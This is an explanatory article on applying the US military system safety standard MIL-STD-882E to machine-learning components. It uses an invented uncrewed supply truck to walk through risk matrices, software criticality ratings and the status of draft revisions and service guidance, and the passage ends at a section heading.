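# Applying the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, to machine-learning components

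## What the standard requires and what a learned component is

MIL-STD-882 is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. It covers how a program finds the hazards in a weapon, vehicle or other system, rates the risk of each, reduces that risk, and has an official accept the risk that remains. The first edition dates from July 1969. The current revision, MIL-STD-882E, is the department's *System Safety* (2012), amended by Change 1 on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as active and current.

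Revision E added software safety practices to the standard. They assume that engineers can learn what a program will do by studying its requirements, design and code. This works poorly for a learned component, which is a part whose behavior comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. For example, an uncrewed supply truck might use a neural network that commands the brakes when it detects a person in a camera image, but no line of the truck's source code would describe what a person looks like.

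### When the standard binds

The standard binds a contractor only through a contract. When a solicitation or contract cites it and names no specific task, only section 3 (definitions) and section 4 (general requirements) are mandatory. Another 25 tasks, covering management, analysis, evaluation and verification, are optional. A program must call out each one by number, because calling out one task does not invoke any other. Appendices A and B are guidance. The software provisions are in section 4.4, so they apply whenever a contract cites the standard. Functional hazard analysis (Task 208), the method Appendix B recommends for finding which software functions affect safety, applies only if the contract calls it out.

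Government staff also have a duty to use the standard. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering defense systems, requires a program's lead systems engineer to use the MIL-STD-882E method for safety, health and environmental risks from system hazards, along with a joint handbook on software safety. The instruction still appears in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's current list of instructions, which includes documents from August 2026. A program office that leaves the standard out of a contract therefore still has this duty, but may lose the contractor's help in meeting it.

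Change 1 mainly added civilian harm to the standard. Hales (2023) listed the changes a month after publication in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The foreword now commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm", and a program must identify its civilian harm requirements along with others, such as those for munitions that resist accidental detonation. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reproduce the new definition of civilian harm in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. It covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives. A learned component that classifies vehicles in an image as military or civilian must therefore meet such requirements along with its others.

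The amendment also put section 4.1 into contractually binding language. The 2012 text refers to a single instruction, DoDI 5000.02, for the officials who may accept risk. The amended scope paragraph, as GlobalSpec gives it, reads "Applicable DoD Instruction (DoDI) 5000 series defines the risk acceptance authorities." Hales lists no changes to the risk tables or to section 4.4, so the 2012 wording of those parts still applies, at least until the revision F that a joint working group is planning. In a May 2026 supplement to its safety rules, the U.S. Air Force directs engineers to section 4.3.4 of the amended text.

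### The eight elements

Section 4.3 sets out a process of eight elements in their usual order, though a program may have to repeat some of them.

1. The program manager and the contractor document their approach: how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply, and how officials will accept risk. They set up a hazard tracking system, a log that follows each hazard through to acceptance. Both sides have access to it, and the government gets rights to the test data and analyses behind it.
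2. Analysts identify hazards. They go through hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment, across the whole life of the system, and they draw on mishap records and experience with similar systems.
3. They assess the risk of each hazard, giving it a severity category and a probability level. They do this for every mode of the system, so maintenance and transport count as well as operation.
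4. They identify possible mitigations and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. The program selects and implements mitigations, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and presents the state of the work at technical reviews.
6. Engineers verify that each measure is in place and validate that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the proper official accepts the risk. The government keeps the system configuration and the documents behind that decision for the life of the system.
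8. After fielding, the program office watches for changes in software, users, missions and mishap data. A new hazard, or a higher risk than the earlier assessment showed, needs a fresh acceptance.

MIL-STD-882 distinguishes between mishaps, hazards and causal factors. For the truck, the mishap is the collision with a person. The hazard is the condition that could lead to it, a moving truck with someone in its path and no braking. The network's failure to see the person is a causal factor, a mechanism that triggers the hazard. A safety engineer who logs "network misclassifies image" as a hazard has left out the condition that connects the error to harm.

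### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Severity has four categories, and a hazard falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity category | Injury or illness | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
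| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or possible hospitalization of at least three people | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard's severity category depends on what the mishap could cause. A truck that could kill one person presents a Catastrophic hazard even if most collisions would cause only bruises.

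Probability levels run from A to E, with F for a hazard that the program has eliminated. The next table combines the standard's risk matrix with the example bands in Appendix A.

| Probability level | Meaning for a single item | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
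| B Probable | Will occur several times | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it will not occur | Below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A Catastrophic hazard is thus High at levels A to C, Serious at D and Medium at E, but never Low. It leaves the matrix only if it reaches level F, which training, warnings and protective equipment cannot achieve. Level D runs from one in a thousand down to one in a million, so a Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,100 gets the same rating as one at 1 in 900,000. An engineer who has just brought such a hazard out of High may have to cut its probability by nearly another factor of a thousand before the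 rating changes again.

The bands are examples from a non-mandatory appendix. A program may define its own numbers if it documents them, and it may use a different matrix if it derives that matrix from the standard's tables and gets formal approval. The department generally prefers representative frequency data to judgment, and assessors use the verbal descriptions when no such data exist.

The numbers measure mishaps over a stated exposure, which may be flight hours, miles driven, missile firings or the life of one item. The choice of exposure can move a hazard to a different cell of the risk matrix. Suppose the truck's braking function fails in a way that kills someone once in 100,000 hours of driving. The probability is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is level D and Serious, but about 0.05 over a truck's life of 5,000 hours, which is level B and High. A reviewer therefore can't interpret a probability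 level without knowing the exposure used.

A network's error rate is different from a mishap probability. When the network misses a person, a mishap results only if the truck is moving toward that person and nothing else stops it in time.

### The order of precedence for mitigations

Section 4.3.4 ranks the remedies for a hazard by effectiveness. The aim is to eliminate the hazard or, if that isn't possible, to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

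The best remedy is to remove the hazard through design, such as by running the supply trucks on a route that people physically cannot enter. If that isn't feasible, engineers change the design to lower the severity or probability of a mishap. Limiting the truck to walking pace would reduce both. The third option is to add engineered features or devices that interrupt the mishap sequence, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts power to the wheels without using the network. Warning devices, such as a horn, rank fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a program should avoid relying on them alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard.

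Gathering more images and retraining the network would, on a plain reading, count as a design alteration, which ranks above the bumper. But the order of precedence assumes that each measure works as its designers expect, and element 6 still requires the program to validate the effect. Engineers know how to do that for a bumper, but it is much harder for a retrained network.

### Why software gets prescribed tasks instead of a failure rate

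The matrix requires a probability, which engineers can often supply for hardware. For example, they can run a thousand valves, count how many stick, and apply that rate to the next valve of the same make. Section 4.4 does not allow a failure probability to be the sole basis for rating software. According to the standard, determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data. Software is generally specific to its application, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability the way they do for hardware.

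Programs do not wear out. A program with a defect fails whenever the triggering conditions arise and otherwise runs correctly, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur in a particular use. A record of safe operation in one aircraft may therefore be weak evidence that the program will be safe in another.

The standard therefore requires programs to rate each software function by the severity of the mishap it could contribute to and by its degree of control over hazardous hardware. The rating determines the minimum analysis and testing tasks. For the most critical functions, the program must analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. The table that yields the rating resembles the risk matrix, but section 4.4 contains an explicit warning that it does not assess risk. Completing the tasks gives engineers more confidence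 that the software will perform as specified, but it does not give them a probability, and they must still judge what risk level the evidence supports.

All of this applies to learned components, because the standard defines software to include computer data as well as computer instructions. A file of fitted parameters therefore falls under section 4.4, together with the code that runs it.

### How a learned component is made

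A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. The truck's network takes in the pixel values of an image and passes them through a series of layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W and b hold its parameters, and φ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The final layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for "person present". A layer of this kind with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about a million parameters, and a vision network may have tens of millions.

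Programmers choose the number and type of layers. The parameters come from training. A team collects images and people label them, marking which ones contain a person. A training program starts from random parameters, computes scores for a batch of images, and measures with a loss function L how far the scores lie from the labels. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

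θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size.

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.2 and −0.4 and an offset of 0. The weighted sum is 0, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.5. If the label is 1, meaning that a person is there, one training step with η = 0.1 and cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, changes the weights to 0.25 and −0.375 and the offset to 0.05. The score for the same inputs rises to about 0.53. Training repeats such steps many thousands of times over the whole collection of images, and nobody decides what any weight should be. With other images, labels or even random starting values, training would produce different parameters, and the network would behave differently on some inputs.

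During training, the team checks results on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the step size and when to stop. It then freezes the parameters and measures performance on a test set used for nothing else. If the test set has 10,000 images with people in them and the network misses 100, the miss rate is 1 percent at the chosen score threshold. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms, causing the truck to brake for shadows.

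To deploy the network, engineers convert it for the vehicle's computer. They often round the parameters to fewer digits to save memory and time, which can change some outputs, so results from before the conversion may not hold for the converted network. They install it beside ordinary code that feeds it images and acts on its scores. Freezing the parameters suits the standard's process because officials accept risk for a particular configuration. A frozen network is one configuration, and on the same hardware the same image will normally produce the same score. If the network kept learning in service, each update would create a component that nobody had assessed.

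### Assumptions that a learned component strains

Requirements analysis works best when the requirements state what the software must do in every relevant case. An engineer can write complete requirements for a function that cuts engine power above a set temperature. For the truck, the engineer can write "detect any person within 30 meters", but nobody can list the pixel patterns that show a person crouching, carrying a crate or half covered by a tarpaulin. The labeled images supply that part of the specification, so any gaps or mistakes in them become part of it too.

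Code analysis depends on logic that a reviewer can read. Appendix B recommends mapping each safety-significant function to the module of code that implements it, and identifying the specific software errors that contribute to hazards. The code that runs a neural network is generic, and the same code can find people or ships depending on which parameter file it loads. Within a file, the same parameters help recognize adults, recognize children and ignore shadows, so there is no separate module to map each function to. A reviewer could check the code line by line, find no error, and still not know whether the truck will stop for someone in a poncho.

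Testing assumes that a limited number of trials can represent all later use. With ordinary code, testers can pick inputs on either side of each point where the program's logic branches and argue that the inputs in between will behave alike. A network has no such visible branch points. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a slight change in them can sometimes reverse the output. The 1 percent miss rate is a real measurement of a kind few ordinary programs have, but it applies to images like those in the test set. If the team took its photographs on clear summer days and the truck drives through snow at dusk, the miss rate could be many times higher, and the team could not tell from the test result.

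## Finding out which rules and guidance apply

No published US standard yet replaces the parts of MIL-STD-882 that fit learned components badly. The Department of Defense has been working on new text since at least January 2021 and has so far produced a draft revision, a list of gaps, service guidance and training courses. A program's safety lead will see all of these cited in proposals and reviews, but most aren't binding until someone writes them into a contract.

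### What already binds a program

For the supply truck, revision E with Change 1 is binding to the extent that the contract cites it. According to DeLuca and Vega's summary of DoDI 5000.88, the government's lead systems engineer "will apply" the MIL-STD-882E method, and the joint software safety handbook "will guide" the engineer toward an acceptable software risk. The handbook is therefore still guidance, even though a binding instruction names it.

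Weapons are subject to further rules. The Department of Defense's system safety page lists DoDI 5000.69, an instruction that requires the services to jointly review the safety of weapons and lasers, and a manual that sets out the steps. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to the unarmed truck. If a later version of the truck carried a gun that its software could aim, the safety lead would have to review both the instruction and the directive again.

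### The 2021 draft of revision F

In January 2021, the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted revision F of the standard. The Air Force is the standard's "preparing activity", meaning it writes and maintains the standard for the whole Department of Defense. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the draft's cover letter, in which the command called revision E's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". Green is a Navy engineer who was speaking in a personal capacity.

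The letter's explanation was that software hazard analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which was no longer a valid assumption. This is only partly right, because a network with frozen parameters can be as repeatable as ordinary code. Hazard analysis is difficult because analysts can't predict the network's scores by reading requirements and code.

The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. However, according to Green, its Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index and the accompanying matrix categories were unfinished, and the AI level of rigor still needed development. Judging by its name, the index would have set how much analysis and testing each learned function needs, as the software criticality index does for other software. Without a finished index, a program had no agreed way to decide which of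 the AI safety tasks the truck's person detector required.

The draft is not binding, but a program office can use one of its tasks by writing the task's full wording into the contract, so that both sides know what the contractor must deliver.

### The working group and its 62 gaps

A month after the draft, on 10 February 2021, the department's standardization executive decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group, and approved its charter on 17 September 2021. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the group had to weigh whether to revise the standard, cancel it, or adopt a civil standard. The voting members come from the services and other defense bodies, and the department's chief digital and AI office is among the specialist participants.

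The charter required the group to consider civil standards before updating anything, and the existing text stayed in force in the meantime. In February 2022, the Department of Defense issued a one-page notice validating revision E, whose AI guidance the Air Force had called woefully lacking about a year earlier.

Hales describes the search for a civil standard to replace MIL-STD-882. The group identified 31 candidates and listed ten essential elements that a replacement had to meet, including a compatible risk matrix, formal risk acceptance, and wording that could bind a contractor. None of the ten concerned machine learning, so a civil standard could have met them all without being any better than revision E for a learned component.

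Only one candidate to replace MIL-STD-882E reached a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 Revision A from the engineering society SAE International. Evaluators found that this standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval of a risk before exposing people to it. The voting members agreed in December 2022 that it could not replace MIL-STD-882E.

In March 2023, the Defense Standardization Council, which oversees such decisions, also told the group to ask civil standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a suitable standard, and to list the shortcomings of revision E. A technical group began the list on 31 May 2023, expecting to finish in two to three months.

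By October 2024 the technical group had identified 62 gaps, given each a priority, and scheduled six review meetings between August and October to discuss them with the voting members. DeLuca and Vega give the total but do not list the gaps, so readers cannot tell how many concern learned components.

If the working group recommended keeping the standard and the council approved, the plan was for the Air Force to prepare revision F in increments and then determine the next one, revision G. The claim that "882F will cover AI" is therefore an expectation. One source for it is an Army safety office briefing by Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, which lists both AI and civilian harm as subjects for revision F.

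### What Change 1 added, and whether it mentions AI

The first update to MIL-STD-882E, Change 1, addressed civilian harm. The Defense Department's 2022 action plan on civilian harm required the standard to be updated by the end of fiscal year 2023. Hales reports that the purpose was to make safety reviews cover certain weapon features, such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or reduce a warhead's yield. The Air Force and the working group finished a draft in June 2023, and the department issued the change on 27 September.

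Besides deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, the new definition mentions other adverse effects on civilians and on the infrastructure and essential services they depend on. Programs consider these "to the extent practicable". The definition concerns harm from military operations during hostilities. If the truck hit a civilian during a peacetime exercise, that would be an ordinary mishap, which the standard already covered.

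This matters for learned components because a safety feature may depend on one. For example, a missile might abort its attack when a network recognizes civilians near the target. The abort feature reduces civilian harm only when the network recognizes the civilians, so the safety lead has to treat a missed detection as a causal factor and can't count the feature as fully effective.

Sources conflict on whether the amended standard mentions AI. The summary of the standard on AcqNotes, a defense acquisition reference site, states that hazards of "autonomy, artificial intelligence, unmanned systems, and autonomous weapon systems" must be assessed. But the amended scope paragraph, which both AcqNotes and GlobalSpec reproduce, refers only to hardware and software. Hales's list of the changes doesn't mention AI or autonomy either.

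Green stated in October 2023, a few weeks after Change 1, that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. But Green's list of standards gives the May 2012 version, so Green may have been describing the text before Change 1. Still, the scope paragraph and Hales's list make it likely that a summary writer added the sentence. A safety lead should not cite the sentence as a requirement without a paragraph number from the amended text.

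Whether the standard contains the sentence makes little difference for the truck. The standard already covers the truck's network as software, and the program must already assess the hazards the network contributes to. The sentence would not add a method for assessing them.

### Guidance from the services

Work for the Navy's ordnance safety office produced fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, which apply to learned components and run from requirements to testing. The tasks are guidelines, and a program outside that office's authority would have to adopt them by contract.

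The Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) chose to rewrite a regulation of its own. Before soldiers receive new equipment, the Army must certify that it is safe for its intended use, and Mutuel judged that the current safety requirements were probably not adapted to systems with AI. AMCOM therefore began updating its Regulation 385-17, which sets the command's policy on software system safety. The process under revision includes these steps:

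- setting the criteria for severity and for the software's degree of control
- determining the level of rigor
- carrying out hazard analyses and the tasks that support software integrity
- assessing problem reports and defects
- working out how much the software contributes to the risk of the whole system

Mutuel marks most of the process as needing to be adapted for AI. The command expected to handle systems ranging from those that assist a person to those whose decisions a person can override, but it did not expect to release systems whose decisions nobody can override. The rewrite was under way in 2024 and would matter most to aircraft and missile programs. The truck's safety lead could borrow from it but would probably not have to follow it.

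DoDI 5000.88 names the *Joint Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, which dates from 2010, two years before revision E of MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense lists the handbook beside AOP-52, NATO's guidance on software safety for munitions.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) is a closer match for the truck, since it names delivering supplies to troops as one use of uncrewed systems. The guide is meant for use with MIL-STD-882 and consists of safety precepts, which are general objectives for managers, designers and operators. The precepts deliberately leave the choice of solution to the program. The later version, announced in the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, includes an assessment of the state of AI and autonomy. Both versions can help a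 team decide what to worry about, but neither provides a way to convert the truck's miss rate into a risk level.

Aircraft programs should also consult Air Force airworthiness advice on machine learning. British programs follow different rules, which center on a reasoned safety argument.

### Training that runs ahead of the standard

The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's acquisition staff, introduces early- and mid-career engineers to AI system safety in its online course ENG 1410. DeLuca and Vega (2024) list the course's lessons in *Workforce Development*. They cover data, algorithm selection, hazards and ways to measure performance. One lesson is about an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index", and another is about how to recognize evidence that a team has completed its AI level-of-rigor tasks.

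Students may therefore learn to use an index that is not in the published standard. A reviewer trained this way might ask the truck's contractor for an AI criticality rating, and the contractor could correctly reply that the contract requires only the software criticality index. The program office should name the index in the contract and attach its definition before signing.

In October 2024, a more advanced AI course was in development, with lessons on hazard analysis and on the AI portions of a safety data package. A general course on software system safety was also in development, but a course on the basics of system safety had no funding. The lack of a basics course could limit who benefits from ENG 1410, which assumes that students already know something about planning a safety program and functional hazard analysis.

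### The position in 2025 and 2026

The October 2024 presentations appear to be the last detailed public account of the revision. Later evidence shows that revision E remains in use. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (September 2025) still treats it as the required standard, and supplements it with a car industry safety standard because MIL-STD-882 gives little detail on which mitigations suit which level of risk. GlobalSpec lists the amended text as the most current version. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force issued a supplement to its mishap prevention rules that adds guidance on system and software safety.

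Revision E is now more than fourteen years old. By the dates in GlobalSpec's document history, no earlier revision lasted longer than about twelve.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers using AI to help develop software. If an AI tool writes the truck's ordinary brake-control code, for example, reviewers can still read and test that code in the usual way. These procedures are not guidance on the network that detects people.

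If revision F appears during the truck's development, it will not automatically change the contract. In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H* notes that the April 2026 revision of MIL-STD-461, the electromagnetic interference standard that the Air Force also prepares, took effect only for programs begun after its release. A program office that wants new AI provisions in an existing contract should expect to negotiate and pay for them.

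### Why the revision has taken so long

The best documented cause is the duty to consider civil standards first. Federal policy directs agencies to use them whenever feasible, and a department manual requires officials to consider an existing civil standard before writing a military one. Hales reports that the council sent the working group back in March 2023 over concerns about whether it had met this duty. The duty explains why the group had to question the civil standards bodies, but not why a nine-point request for information, in final draft by June 2023, was still unreleased in October 2024.

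Mutuel's broader reasons are that technology and operating concepts change faster than officials can update regulations, the Army has lost expertise, and safety staff face several simultaneous reforms with competing aims. Mutuel concludes that local initiatives are needed to develop guidance, as AMCOM was attempting to do with Regulation 385-17.

The technical content was also hard to settle. The 2021 draft, which predated the working group, was missing its criticality index. In September 2025, the DEVCOM Armaments Center's *DEVCOM AC Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Systems Engineering (SE) Perspectives* (2025) named system safety as one pillar of trustworthy AI, but methods for stress-testing learned systems and qualifying them for use were still the subject of research talks. With Change 1, the department amended the standard in a few months because it had a deadline and a narrow subject.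 Work on machine learning had neither, and a faster procedure alone would not have produced an agreed method to put in the text.

### Status of each document

| Document | Status | What it offers for learned components |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 | Binding where a contract cites it; the most current version in GlobalSpec's catalog | Covers them as software; no specific method |
| DoDI 5000.88 | Binding on government engineering staff | Requires the 882E method and names the joint handbook as guidance |
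| DoDI 5000.69 | Binding for weapons and lasers | Joint safety review of the whole system |
| DoDD 3000.09 | Binding for autonomy in weapon systems; excludes systems that are not weapons | Rigorous verification and realistic testing |
| Revision F, January 2021 draft | Draft without force | Some AI tasks; criticality index unfinished |
| Revisions F and G, working group plan | Conditional plan in October 2024 | AI expected in F, according to Mutuel |
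| AMCOM Regulation 385-17 | Command policy; AI rewrite under way in 2024 | Rewrite adapts the software safety process to AI |
| Navy level-of-rigor tasks | Guidance unless a contract adopts them | Fourteen tasks written for AI |
| Joint software safety handbook (2010) | Guidance | General software method, older than revision E |
| Unmanned systems safety guides | Advice | General safety objectives; the update assesses the state of AI |
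| ENG 1410 | Training | Lessons on an AI criticality index and AI level-of-rigor tasks |
| Accelerated Mission Software guidance | In effect since 8 September 2026 | Concerns AI as a tool for developing software |

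## Rating how critical a learned function is

No AI criticality index is in force, so a program rates a learned function with the same procedure it uses for any other software. The result is a software criticality index (SwCI) from 1 to 5, where a lower number means more analysis and testing. Only SwCI 1 requires analysis of the code itself. A neural network's behavior isn't visible in its code, so a contractor has a strong reason to argue for SwCI 2.

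The uncrewed supply truck and its numbers are invented to illustrate how the rating works. The truck drives between depots at up to 8 meters per second (about 18 miles per hour), and ordinary code commands the brakes when the network's score for "person present" passes a threshold.

### From a list of functions to a severity

The Department of Defense sets out the rating steps in Task 208, the functional hazard analysis. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is a guide to carrying them out.

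Analysts start by breaking the system into parts and listing everything each part does. They compare what the specification calls for with what they think the system could do, since commercial parts in particular may have undocumented functions. They also list things the system must never do. The truck's functions would include detecting people, commanding the brakes, following a route and recording video, and the things it must never do would include releasing the brakes while someone stands in front of it.

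Analysts then consider four ways in which each function could fail. For braking, the results might look like this:

| Failure scenario | What happens on the truck | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| The function is unavailable | The network misses a person and the truck drives on | Death |
| The function malfunctions | The truck brakes hard for a shadow | The vehicle behind hits it, injuring the driver |
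| The function acts out of sequence | The truck releases its brakes before the person has moved away | Death |
| The function acts at the wrong time | The network detects the person too late to stop | Death |

Each result gets a severity category, and the function takes the worst one. The guide uses unmitigated severity, so a bumper or an attentive operator does not lower it. Braking for people is therefore rated Catastrophic. Devoid and Middendorf take the same view of self-driving cars in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, because an unreliable object classifier could easily kill occupants or pedestrians.

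Under the standard, a function is "safety-critical" if its worst consequence is Catastrophic or Critical, and "safety-related" if its worst consequence is Marginal or Negligible. "Safety-significant" covers both. Video recording has no safety consequence if nothing else uses the video.

Next, analysts map each safety-significant software function to the module that implements it. A network can't be divided into modules by function, so the practical course is to give the whole parameter file the rating of the most critical function it serves. The same applies to the code that prepares the network's images and acts on its scores.

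### The control categories and the matrix

The software control category (SCC) describes how much control the software has and what else could prevent a mishap. Some categories include both software that controls hardware and software that gives people information.

| SCC | Software that controls hardware | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls potentially safety-significant hardware, with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention to prevent a mishap | No separate definition |
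| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and intervene | Displays information that requires immediate operator action; a fault or delay will allow a mishap |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete; redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | Produces safety-critical information for critical decisions; several redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
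| 4 Influential | No separate definition | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware | Provides and carries no safety-significant information |

The engineer finds the row for the severity and the column for the control category, and reads off the SwCI:

| Severity | SCC 1 | SCC 2 | SCC 3 | SCC 4 | SCC 5 |
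|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

This matrix does not use probability. A detector that misses one person in a hundred gets the same index as one that misses one in a million, so retraining cannot improve the rating. Only a change in severity or control can do that. An index of 1 means that the program must put more work into analyzing and testing the design, not that the design is unacceptable.

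Programs can tailor the matrix with formal approval, though Appendix B advises that a tailored version should require at least as much work as the original. Under the standard, a program that leaves SwCI 1 tasks unfinished must record a High risk, and one that leaves SwCI 2 tasks unfinished must record a Serious risk. The U.S. Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex has a local version that labels the categories A to E and treats a Serious software risk as High, so unfinished tasks at either level would count as High there.

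### The truck in categories 1, 2 and 3

If the network is the only part of the system that can stop the truck when a person is in its path, the braking function belongs in software control category 1. Combined with Catastrophic severity, that category gives a Software Criticality Index (SwCI) of 1.

Suppose engineers add a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything ahead and applies the brakes through its own circuit. If the scanner can act in time, the function moves to category 2, but the index is still SwCI 1, so the software tasks are not reduced. The scanner may greatly reduce the risk of a collision, and the program can count that in its risk assessment.

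The scanner must be able to find the person without help from the network. The standard's note on category 2 assumes that fault detection will alert the control entity when it needs to act. Ordinary software often fails in ways that a monitor can detect, such as a crash or a missed deadline. But a network that misses a person usually returns a normal-looking low score on time, so a monitor that checks only whether the network is running would not detect the failure.

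In the notes, category 1 also includes complex functions with "interacting parallel processors", and category 2 covers moderately complex ones with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". Vision networks commonly run on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, so a reviewer who took these notes literally could keep the truck in category 1 despite the scanner. That would not change the rating of a Catastrophic function, but it would make a Critical one SwCI 1 instead of SwCI 2.

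Only category 3 would bring the truck to SwCI 2, and adding a second backup is not enough to qualify for that category. Category 3 software issues commands that a control entity must complete, whereas the truck's brakes engage as soon as the software commands them. Requiring someone to confirm each braking command would make the truck more dangerous, because it would keep moving until the confirmation arrived. The category's wording suits commands that are dangerous to carry out, such as firing a weapon, but the danger with the truck is that the software fails to command braking.

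Engineers could meet the wording by reversing the logic. The brakes would stay on by default, and the software would issue a command to proceed only when the network detected a clear path. The truck would move only if a separate controller, using the scanner, also detected a clear path. If the network missed a person, the controller would not complete the command.

Even then, the rating could be challenged. The standard does not define "control entity", so the program and its reviewers would have to agree that the term covers a controller as well as a person. Category 3 also calls for redundant, independent mechanisms in the plural, which suggests that the scanner alone is not enough. A pressure-sensitive bumper might serve as another mechanism at walking pace, but at 8 meters per second it would react only after the truck had hit someone.

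### A Navy study of the rating procedure

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy, Sivapragasam and Loren Edwards examined whether this procedure works for learned functions. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the research. The team invented a delivery system based on real Navy research projects and analyzed it as if it were an acquisition program.

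In the scenario, two robots carry hazardous, valuable packages to a single recipient, riding part of the way on pickup trucks and walking the rest. A machine-learning mission planner supplies the route. Near the destination, a neural network takes over the steering and identifies the recipient by side profile among other people who may look similar. Most of its training images are synthetic. The team defined delivery to the wrong person as a Catastrophic mishap.

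The robots must also arrive together, so another learned function adjusts their speed and direction. The recipient will leave after the first delivery, so a late robot might hand its package to somebody else. Timing is therefore a safety-significant function too, and analysts who looked only at the recognition network would have missed it.

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in the rating step. Analysts assign the severity, control category and index the same way whether or not a function is learned. This is plausible because the matrix doesn't depend on how the software works internally. But the evidence is thin, consisting of one team's judgment about a fictional system still under construction. The team did not have separate groups rate the same functions to see if they agreed.

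Mutuel, by contrast, lists the criteria for software control among the things the Army must adapt for AI. The truck example suggests that both views are partly right. Engineers can still read the index from the matrix as usual, but they must first decide what counts as detecting a network's mistake or completing its command, and the standard gives little guidance on either. Devoid and Middendorf also argue that an ordinary software safety program cannot cover learned components, but their objection concerns hazards from training data and operating conditions, which the index was never meant to find.

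The Navy team added three columns to the analysis worksheet. The first records whether the function is an "AI type", which it is if it scores at least one point on a two-part test:

- Developers built the algorithm from approximations of data, such as simulated images, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics.
- Developers built it from samples that cover only part of the population it will meet in use.

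The truck's detector scores a point on the second part because no collection of photographs includes every person it will encounter. It scores another if the developers used synthetic images. The test avoids arguments about what "AI" means, but a straight line fitted to sensor readings would also qualify, and few engineers would want to scrutinize that as closely as a vision network.

In the next column, the developer must justify using AI by explaining why traditional code would not work, perhaps after dividing the problem into smaller groups of cases. For the truck, traditional code could use the scanner to stop for any solid object ahead. The program would need the network only if the truck had to distinguish people from things it may safely drive through, such as tall grass.

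In the last column, the developer justifies the function's autonomy by documenting whether a person or conventional technology could check the function. If neither could, the developer must document the function's weaknesses, including its expected success rate and where its training data came from. The developer must also say whether outsiders will review the data and validate the success rate.

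These columns give reviewers a record they can challenge while the program can still change the design. They do not affect the index.

### Adding a human to lower the rating

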